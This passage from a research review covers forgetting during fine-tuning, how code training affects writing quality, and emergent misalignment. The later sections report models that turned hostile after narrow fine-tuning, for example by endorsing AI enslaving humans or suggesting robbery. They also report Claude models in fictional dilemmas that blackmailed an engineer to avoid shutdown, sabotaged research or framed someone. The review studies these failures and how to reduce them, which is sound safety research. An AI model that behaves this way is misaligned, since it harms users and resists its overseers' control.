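| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases, and when the new task was general knowledge, they also improved performance on it. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting in the smaller model and larger gains in instruction following in the 8-billion-parameter model.

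Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting but did not match the higher rate's gains on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Their batches of 64 or 128 examples were much larger than the 16 that Joshi and colleagues often used, so their models took fewer steps per pass. This may explain part of the disagreement.

The results from Joshi and colleagues mainly challenge the claim that a model must train on its own samples to avoid large shifts. They are compatible with the claim that larger shifts cause more forgetting, because a lower learning rate usually keeps a model closer to where it started. They also do not directly refute *RL's Razor*, which already included SFT runs with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, and compared the best trade-offs rather than the highest scores on the new task. Joshi and colleagues did not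 repeat those experiments.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only example replies. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses examples to train a model on its own samples. One copy of the model acts as the teacher and another as the student:

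1. The student receives a prompt and writes a reply.
2. The teacher receives the same prompt with an example reply, and an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. At each position in the student's reply, the program compares the two models' probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training. The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of problems without examples and 100% with them. The model with an example in its prompt was also closer to the original model (0.68 nats) than a model trained by SFT was (1.26 nats).

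Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on tool use, chemistry and medical questions in turn. With SDFT, the model learned each task and stayed good at the earlier ones, but with SFT its performance on each task fell once training moved on to the next. SDFT also taught new facts better. After training on material about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly with SDFT and 80% with SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 98% with SDFT and 80% with SFT.

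SFT on medical examples that contained no reasoning shortened the replies of the reasoning model Olmo 3 7B Think by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT on the same examples shortened its replies by 9% and raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from examples in the prompt. SDFT also had difficulty teaching models to write out their reasoning if they did not already do so. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although they had been given no such text.

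For each method they compared with SDFT, the researchers chose the settings that scored highest on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead added the gain on the new task to the change in average score across nine earlier abilities, and chose the SFT and SDFT settings with the highest total. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SDFT gain | SDFT loss elsewhere |
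|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT and SDFT performed about equally well on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. After bar exam training, the mathematics score fell by about 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT. If losses elsewhere were limited to 3 points, SFT could raise the bar exam score by only 7.3 points, compared with 18.5 for SDFT.

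SDFT also worked well over a wider range of learning rates, which helps developers who cannot test many settings. But poor settings could still hurt performance on other tasks, which fell by another 3.1 points when the bar exam settings were chosen by the new task alone, for a gain of only 0.1 points on that task.

### What remains in dispute

Both sides have shown that SFT can cause severe forgetting but does not always do so. They disagree about whether SFT with careful settings can match training on the model's own samples. The bar exam results suggest that on some tasks it cannot. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also supports the on-policy side. In its programming experiments, models trained with SFT on a self-teacher's successful replies learned less and forgot more than models trained on-policy with the same kind of teacher.

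In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) made the best attempt so far to separate the possible causes, and their results support the opposite conclusion. They trained small Llama models (the students) to match the token probabilities of larger ones (the teachers) on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They independently varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate.

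Average performance on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2–14.0 points at 0.00005. The source of the training text made much less difference. At the same learning rate, the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy text. With forward KL, accuracy on the new tasks was 71–73% in every condition, so the lower learning rate avoided most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy on the new tasks. On-policy text did help the models solve harder versions of the arithmetic puzzles.

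These results show that on-policy text is not always necessary to prevent forgetting, but they do not settle the comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning. The students received their teachers' probabilities for every possible token, much more information than a single example reply or a reward provides. The teachers also came from the same model family as the students, so their text was probably more familiar to the students than much SFT data is.

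A more decisive experiment would train copies of one model on correct replies from three sources: a different model, the starting model, and the model as it trains. All runs would use the same loss, with many learning rates and batch sizes tried for each source. The new task should be one where gains tend to lower performance on other tasks, such as the bar exam. If the best runs from each source retained earlier abilities equally well at the same accuracy on the new task, the reported advantage of on-policy data would mostly be due to the choice of learning rate and batch size. If on-policy data still did better, the next step could be to compare runs with equal KL divergence from the starting model. An advantage that remained would mean that on-policy data helps in some way other than by keeping the model close to where it started.

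The same experiment could test whether KL divergence gives early warning of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues looked for signs that developers could detect without testing old abilities, but neither the size of the weight changes nor the loss on the new task distinguished the harmful runs. They did not report the KL divergence on the new task, which *RL's Razor* predicts would distinguish them. Retesting the worst runs with different prompts and after brief retraining would show how much the models had really lost.

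## What code-focused training does to general performance

Much of recent post-training is on programming and mathematics because a program can check the answers. A model that improves at these subjects may get worse at other tasks for several reasons. Training may change weights that other tasks depend on, which is the interference described in the previous section. The reward may favour a style, such as very terse explanations, that the model carries over to other tasks. Or the developers may put less data and testing into other abilities when they build a new model.

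Users would notice a decline in each case, but the remedies differ. Interference calls for gentler training or more varied data, a carried-over style calls for a different reward, and neglect calls for more work on the neglected ability.

### Why averages mislead

Most studies of forgetting compare a model's average score before and after training. If a model forgets 100 facts and learns 100 others, its average stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that such changes should not cancel out, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare the model's answers question by question and count two kinds of change:

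- forgetting = the share of questions the model got right before training and wrong after it;
- backward transfer = the share it got wrong before training and right after it.

The change in accuracy is backward transfer (the share of questions the model newly gets right) minus forgetting (the share it newly gets wrong). A fall from 80% to 70% could therefore mean that the model forgot 10% of the questions and gained none, or that it forgot 30% and gained 20%.

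Lucky guesses complicate the count on multiple-choice tests. If a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training, about 25% of its answers will go from right to wrong, although it never knew any of them. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses, there is then one lucky guess on average:

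share correct by luck = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

The table applies this to a fall from 80% to 70% on questions with four options.

| Share of questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20% | 30% |
| Correct by luck | 6.7% | 10% |
| Known | 73.3% | 60% |

Suppose 10% of the answers went from right to wrong after training and none went the other way. The correction is the share correct by luck before training multiplied by the share wrong after it, which is 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%. Subtracting this leaves 8% for forgetting. Harmon and colleagues print "about 6%" for this example, but their formula gives 8%. Before training, 73.3% of the answers were correct without luck, so forgetting could not exceed 73.3%.

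The correction is probably too small. It assumes that after training the model gets 30% of its earlier lucky guesses wrong, the same share as for all questions. But if the model still doesn't know those answers, it will get 75% of them wrong. Suppose a model's knowledge doesn't change and its accuracy stays at 80%, but it guesses again on the questions it doesn't know. About 5% of its answers would go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The correction subtracts only 1.3 percentage points from each, so the method would still give 3.7% forgetting and 3.7% backward transfer. Small values of both measures are therefore weak evidence that training changed what the model knows.

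Even a large value doesn't prove that the model has lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues point out that the model may still have the knowledge but fail to produce it in response to the test's prompt.

### Qwen's coding and mathematics models

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks that cover close to 100 subjects. Their clearest cases of specialisation are Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which the Qwen team made by continuing to pretrain general base models on very large collections of code or mathematics. This stage comes before instruction training, so it shows the effect of the subject matter separately from the effect of learning to chat.

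Forgetting was low to moderate and similar across subjects, and larger models forgot less. The specialised training rarely improved performance in other subjects. The mathematics models forgot significantly more than the coding models, though the test set-up may explain part of the difference. Harmon and colleagues limited the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to about 4,000 tokens but allowed most other models 32,000, so that model may have run out of tokens on some questions.

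Some of the measured loss came from the format of the answers. In additional tests without example questions in the prompt, a coding model might answer "Who was the president of the US?" and then add code, often repeating the answer inside it. A grading program may then fail to find the answer. Adding a few examples to the prompt reduced the problem, which suggests that the model had kept at least some of the knowledge and had mainly become worse at following instructions.

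The table summarises the results for each kind of training, in the researchers' own terms. "Reasoning training" means SFT or reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write out its reasoning.

| Training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | low to moderate | low |
| Instruction tuning | low to moderate, with peaks in culture and knowledge | moderate, mainly in mathematics |
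| Reasoning training from a base model | mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and large in culture | large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | low | low |
| Same starting point, much more data from a broad mix (OpenThinker) | low to moderate | moderate |
| Same starting point, much more data on code (OpenCodeReasoner) | high | low |

OpenCodeReasoner provides the study's strongest evidence that training heavily on code can lower scores elsewhere, but the researchers found that much of this loss, too, may come from weaker instruction following. On multiple-choice questions with numbers in the options, the model gave the number instead of the letter the test asked for. Other models trained for reasoning about code put their answers inside Python programs. An answer style carried over from training explains these cases at least as well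 as interference with stored knowledge does. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could regrade the same answers by hand, ignoring format, and check how much of the loss remained.

The losses in most of these models were smaller than earlier research would suggest. Harmon and colleagues cite work in which training on a sequence of tasks lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about 10%. Such experiments often train a model on one narrow task after another, whereas developers of widely used models usually mix many kinds of data. The difference between OpenThinker and OpenCodeReasoner also suggests that mixing data limits the losses, but the two differ in other respects, and no single factor explained all the results for models trained on large amounts of reasoning data.

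### Teaching a model a rare programming language

A small experiment shows what general ability a model can lose through light specialised training. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write programs in Form, a language that particle physicists use to process very long algebraic expressions. Form seems to be almost absent from language models' training data. Without documentation, none of the models tested, including one with 756 billion parameters, wrote a valid program for any of 100 open-ended tasks.

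The training data consisted of 3,558 programs and 1,075 questions and answers about the language. Chargeishvili used a version of LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, here 0.5% of the total. The model's score on 664 tasks with fully specified instructions rose from 0% to 97.7%. The next table shows its scores on three general tests.

| Test | Before | After | Questions |
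|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.5% | 73.9% | 9,183 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0% | 90.5% | 200 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 63.4% | 62.8% | 164 |

The drops on GSM8K and HumanEval are only three problems and one problem, respectively, so they could easily be due to chance. The drop on MMLU is about 240 questions, too many to dismiss as chance. Each MMLU prompt included five example questions with answers, so confusion about the format is a less likely explanation than it was for the Qwen coding models. Mild interference is a plausible explanation.

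Chargeishvili concludes that the method prevents catastrophic forgetting. The averages only partly support this, because a net loss of 2.6 percentage points on MMLU could hide much larger losses and gains on individual questions. The experiment also doesn't show how much LoRA helped limit the loss, which would require a comparison with a model trained on the same data with all its weights free to change.

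A second version of the model, trained only on 2,465 fully specified tasks, scored 96.1% on new tasks of that kind. On the 100 open-ended tasks, however, only 29% of its programs ran without errors, compared with 83% for the model trained on the full mix. The amount of data does not explain the gap, because on an earlier version of the open-ended test, a model trained on 2,316 mixed examples scored 83.2%, while the one trained on fully specified tasks scored 26.7%.

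The narrow training helped the model write code from open-ended instructions, but much less than the varied training did. Chargeishvili says the narrow training destroyed this ability, but before any training none of the model's programs for these tasks ran, so it had no such ability in Form to lose. When the prompt included a guide to the language, the narrowly trained model reached 62% and the original model 34%. The narrow training generalised poorly, which a developer can easily mistake for forgetting if the comparison leaves out the original model.

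Even 83% overstates how well the better model performed, because it counts all programs that run, even if their results are wrong. On the 89 tasks where Form could compare the model's output with a reference solution, the two matched 18% of the time. Some instructions left details open, so a reasonable program could fail this check.

### When code and mathematics training helps elsewhere

Training on mathematics or code can also improve other abilities. Harmon and colleagues found that teaching base models to reason greatly improved their performance in logic as well as mathematics.

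Part of this gain comes from better use of what the model already knew, since almost any training on questions and answers teaches a base model to answer in the required form. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer to this improvement. They found little gain in other subjects among models that could already follow instructions before learning from a small set of reasoning examples.

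The training method also seems to matter. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning transferred well, whereas SFT often made the model forget general abilities and shifted its output distribution much further.

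This result agrees with the KL account of forgetting in the previous section, though gentler training settings might have reduced the losses from SFT. Harmon and colleagues compared finished models from different developers and saw similar patterns of forgetting and backward transfer after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Their comparison is less controlled because the models also differed in their data and starting points.

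Neither study gives reason to think that training on mathematics or code must harm everything else. But both mainly used tests with definite answers, which provide little evidence of how clearly a model writes.

### Writing in GPT-5.2 and Claude

OpenAI has linked worse writing in GPT-5.2 to its focus on technical work. In January 2026, a developer told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found the model's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

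Altman attributes the worse writing to neglect. The work that went into an older model's prose does not automatically carry over to a new model, so the new one can write worse even if none of its training harmed its writing. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it promoted the model's natural conversation and help with writing, but its announcement of GPT-5.2 focused on spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects.

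His account does not rule out the other causes. Rewards for technical work could also have made the text hard to read if they favoured dense explanations. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta that also complained of worse translation and a flatter tone. A terse style alone would not explain worse translation as easily, but this is one reviewer's impression, not a controlled test.

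In September 2026, Jackson Kernion, an engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude at Anthropic, gave a more specific explanation when asked why Claude Opus 4.6 was the last Claude model to write well. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse", IT之家, 2026), Kernion said that later models had focused more on mathematics and code. They had also received a lot of training in writing technical explanations for other AI models, which he considered the main reason for their odd style.

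According to Kernion, a language model can hold far more in working memory than a person can and notices finer details, so an explanation that suits a model can be much too dense for a person. He traced the problem to the rewards, some of which favour text that helps an AI model understand, while others favour text that people find easy to follow. The more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward short, readable explanations to compensate.

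This is mainly carried-over style, although the shift in priorities suggests some neglect too. Kernion was well placed to know how Anthropic trained the models, but the report contains no experiment that varied one reward and kept the rest of the training the same.

### Measuring how hard the prose is to read

Complaints about style could reflect taste, so researchers have looked for features of the text that they can count. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, chose features that earlier research had linked to slower or more difficult reading:

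- clauses that leave out "that", as in "the cake she baked";
- nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar the meeting";
- verbs for people or animals used with things, as in "this asymmetry bites";
- three or more nouns in a row;
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically;
- word pairs that never occur in a comparison collection of texts.

The sample contained 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. Nine of the models were recent, including some from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, and the other five were small open models. All nine recent models used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and they more often described things with verbs that normally apply to people or animals.

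The human texts are an imperfect comparison because the researchers used film subtitles to represent conversation and posts from a question-and-answer site to represent coding help. They therefore also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same meaning. The original sentences generally had more of the difficult features than the translated ones.

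Rare word combinations declined strongly for the recent models, but little or not at all for the Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model. Machine translation alone is unlikely to explain that difference, because it tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, which would make almost any text look plainer. The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations and coding sessions.

The Olmo 3 models are especially useful here because they share a base model. The effects were larger in Instruct than in the base model, and largest in Think, the model that writes out its reasoning. If developers had simply neglected style, there would be no particular reason for the text to become denser than the base model's, so the pattern suggests that something in post-training made it denser. It does not show that rewards were responsible, because Think's SFT data came from two other reasoning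 models and Think may have copied their style.

Clark and colleagues counted features but did not time people reading. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a model trained on eye-movement records to predict reading times for human texts and for rewrites by language models. The rewrites had higher predicted times per word, especially when they were much shorter than the originals, but they had fewer words, so their total predicted reading time was slightly lower. Dense text can therefore save a reader time, at least when the reader understands it the first time. Predicted reading times do not measure whether people understood or remembered the text.

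### A reward for short sentences

Clark and colleagues tested whether a reward could produce such a style by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most sentences had a longer and a shorter correct form, for example with or without an optional "that". They used GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward.

The reweighting formula shows why a small penalty can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model uses each form half the time and the shorter one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.04, the value the researchers used in half of their set-ups, the shorter form would become exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12, times as likely as the longer one, so the model would use it 92% of the time. At β = 0, nothing limits the shift, and the model that maximizes reward always uses the shorter form.

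In every run with a length penalty but no KL penalty, the model came to use the short form almost always. With a KL penalty, the share of short forms rose more gradually as the length penalty increased. People choose between the two forms according to context. For instance, they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

When neither penalty applied, some runs ended with only long forms and others with only short ones. Both forms earned the same reward in those runs, so this looks like reinforcement learning's tendency to settle on one of several equally good answers. When the length penalty applied, it determined which form the model settled on.

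The preference also spread to constructions not in the training data. The model began to leave out "that" after "sure" and "so". There was much less evidence of a general tendency towards shorter wording. Of four unrelated constructions, only the choice between forms such as "the roof of the house" and "the house's roof" shifted towards the shorter one, and only without a KL penalty.

The experiment by Clark and colleagues is direct evidence that a reward can change grammar and that the change can carry over to similar sentences, but it supports only one step of the explanation for Claude's prose. They penalised length directly and did not train on mathematics or code, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards for correct answers create the same pressure. They argue that limits on context length could create this pressure, because compact notes help a model fit a long solution into limited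 space. They also note that people's judgements tend to reward longer replies, which makes preference training a less likely source of compression.

A developer can reduce the problem, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Clark and colleagues compared it with Opus 5 on seven measures in three settings, and it had less of the difficult feature in 19 of the 21 comparisons. In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The marketing agency Graphite also found an improvement, using a different method. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Graphite compared articles by people and models on 9,974 topics. Its measure of how far a model's choice of words differs from people's fell 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns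 that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did.

Kernion said that Anthropic had found a better balance in Opus 5.5 and that he had not been as satisfied with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, though he did not claim that Opus 5.5 wrote better than Opus 4.6. The improvement fits his account of the rewards, but more effort on writing could also explain it. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by training copies of one model on the same technical problems and changing only who had to understand the solutions. If the copy rewarded for explaining its work to other models became harder for people to read than the copy rewarded only for correct answers, a lack of training in writing for people could not explain the difference, because neither copy would have had any.

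## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour on unrelated questions

In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, a penalty on length affected the constructions in the training data and a few closely related ones. Other fine-tuning has much broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper that later appeared in Nature, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas, the effect is now called emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of ability that code training can cause, because the model may still be able to give a good answer when it gives a malicious one.

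### The insecure-code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each followed by code with a security flaw that neither the user nor the reply mentioned. After SFT on this data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time to a larger set. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Among the open models tested, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

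Betley and colleagues also trained control models. One learned from secure code. Another learned from the same flawed code, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Both showed almost no misalignment, so flawed code alone can't explain the hostile answers. The hostile answers depended on training examples in which the assistant gave flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it and didn't warn them.

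Training data other than code can also cause the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same areas did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

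Their test used 44 prompts and a fairly strict definition of misalignment, which covered answers that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. An answer that only expressed a wish for more power did not count.

### Which author would write this?

The leading explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of author, which researchers call personas, and that fine-tuning changes how much weight it gives to each. The output distribution would then be a mixture over personas, similar to the mixture over tasks in Kotha and colleagues' account of forgetting.

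Suppose there are only two authors, a careful one and a malicious one with a starting weight of 0.1%. The careful author leaves an undisclosed flaw in 5% of programs and the malicious author in 50%. If a user asks for insecure code for a class, both write it 95% of the time. The table applies Bayes' rule, as in the Bayesian reading of preference training, to three examples of undisclosed flaws and to three of requested insecure code.

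| Training example | Probability, careful author | Probability, malicious author | Ratio | Malicious author's weight after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flawed code, flaw not disclosed | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 50% |
| flawed code, requested for a class | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1% |
| secure code | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.015% |

Each undisclosed flaw multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by 10. Requested flaws leave the odds unchanged because they are not evidence of who wrote them. If the malicious author's higher weight carries over to other prompts, the model's answers to those prompts change too. For example, a malicious author with a weight of 50% who gives hostile answers 40% of the time would make 20% of all answers hostile.

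SFT does not apply Bayes' rule exactly. If each author had its own score, one training step would change that score by η × (the author's weight after seeing the example − the author's current weight), where η is the step size. An example with an undisclosed flaw would raise the malicious author's score by only 0.009η if that author's current weight were 0.1%, but by 0.43η if it were 10%. An author with a low initial weight would therefore gain weight slowly at first and then much faster.

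The account also has to explain why training makes the malicious author more likely, instead of teaching the model that even a careful author writes flawed code. In the example, learning that would reduce the loss from about 3.0 to zero and leave other answers unchanged, while switching completely to the malicious author would reduce it only to 0.69. One possible reason is that the model can already represent the malicious author, so a small change to the weights is enough to make that author more likely. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can change a weight matrix in only one direction, was enough to cause the effect.

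Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. The grader gave only a single number per reply, which contains far less information than a full example of how a malicious assistant writes, so the model probably already had a suitable persona. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes referred to characters such as a "bad boy persona", whereas the original model often described itself as ChatGPT.

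Models trained on obviously wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. The persona account predicts this, because absurd advice is more likely to come from a satirist. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment, but the grader classed satirical answers as incoherent, which may explain part of the difference.

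### Persona features inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for these personas in GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into many features, each active on only a small share of text. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then tested each one by steering, that is, adding the feature's direction to the model's activity while it generates text.

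The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other strong features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Among the models tested, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

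Steering is better evidence than the correlation because researchers change the feature deliberately. Steering shows that the feature can control misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning produces them through this feature alone. Different training sets activated different combinations of features, and none of the fine-tuned models behaved exactly like a model steered with a single feature.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

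### How quickly further training reverses it

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model already trained on 6,000 insecure programs, this time using either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The health advice was unrelated to programming, so the return to normal behaviour carried over from one subject to another, as the misalignment had.

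The reversal was incomplete, because some kinds of misbehaviour on a broader set of tests were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have suppressed the hostile answers but left more of the habit of writing insecure code.

Part of such a rapid recovery can come from superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned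 model again. They used a smaller model and different data, so their result does not overturn the GPT-4o finding, but a comparison matched for length would make that finding more convincing.

### Why the rates vary so much

Many models barely show the effect when trained on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose on all six tests. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, showed a significant increase in both of two training runs that differed only in their random seed.

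The use of insecure code may explain part of this low number. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice did. They also report that other researchers used different narrow datasets and reached a misalignment rate of 40% in a model with only 14 billion parameters. 99% of that model's answers were coherent, so the misalignment was not simply a side effect of a broken model.

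In other cases, incoherence is a bigger problem. During reinforcement learning, o3-mini's answers became less coherent as they became more misaligned, so Wang and colleagues analysed earlier versions in which less than 5% of answers were incoherent. They also found that a few steps of SFT on harmless human-written text could make GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned. Reported rates of misalignment therefore depend on how a study treats incoherent answers. Rao and colleagues, for instance, counted an answer as misaligned only if an AI judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

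*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* attributes the effect to excessive training rather than to a new malicious character. It also found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more (correlation −0.60). The paper acknowledges that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Models with higher initial scores also have more room to decline, which could contribute to the correlation.

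*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests another possibility, that the model's ability to represent personas breaks down. It compared training on insecure and secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four. A general breakdown, unlike a switch to a malicious persona, would make a model worse at playing any character. The steering results fit a switch somewhat better, because subtracting a single feature suppressed most hostile answers, but a test for hostility would not detect damage to other personas.

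Alignment also varies between questions within one model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The result therefore depends partly on what the model already associated with the question. Across different learning schedules, they found no strong runs that kept better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This does not rule out overtraining, because a run stopped earlier would have a higher loss and so fall outside that comparison.

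Emergent misalignment is different from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on a standard jailbreaking test, because their models became harmful mainly when answering harmless questions. Separately, fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### Training on reasons instead of cases

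If a few thousand bad examples can change a model's general character, good examples might improve it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

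| Training data | Size in tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| similar dilemmas in which it also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| more dilemmas of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first dataset of dilemmas, the AI never took the unethical option, yet the rate fell by only a third. Adding the AI's reasons for its choices reduced the rate much more. The mixture of authors may explain this. An AI may decline to sabotage a rival for many reasons, including not noticing the opportunity, so the choice alone is weak evidence of its character. An explanation of why sabotage would be wrong is stronger evidence, because an author with good values is much more likely to write one.

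The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data on similar dilemmas, even though in the advice conversations the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no tools to act with. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but did not improve the audit score by a similar amount. Developers who train this way risk losing the test as a warning sign while most of the underlying problem remains.

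In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered far more than their coming from a different setting.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think that Claude's earlier safety training, mostly chat, had not prepared it to act with tools, so it behaved like the AI characters in its pretraining text. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.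 In other experiments, the improvements from the documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

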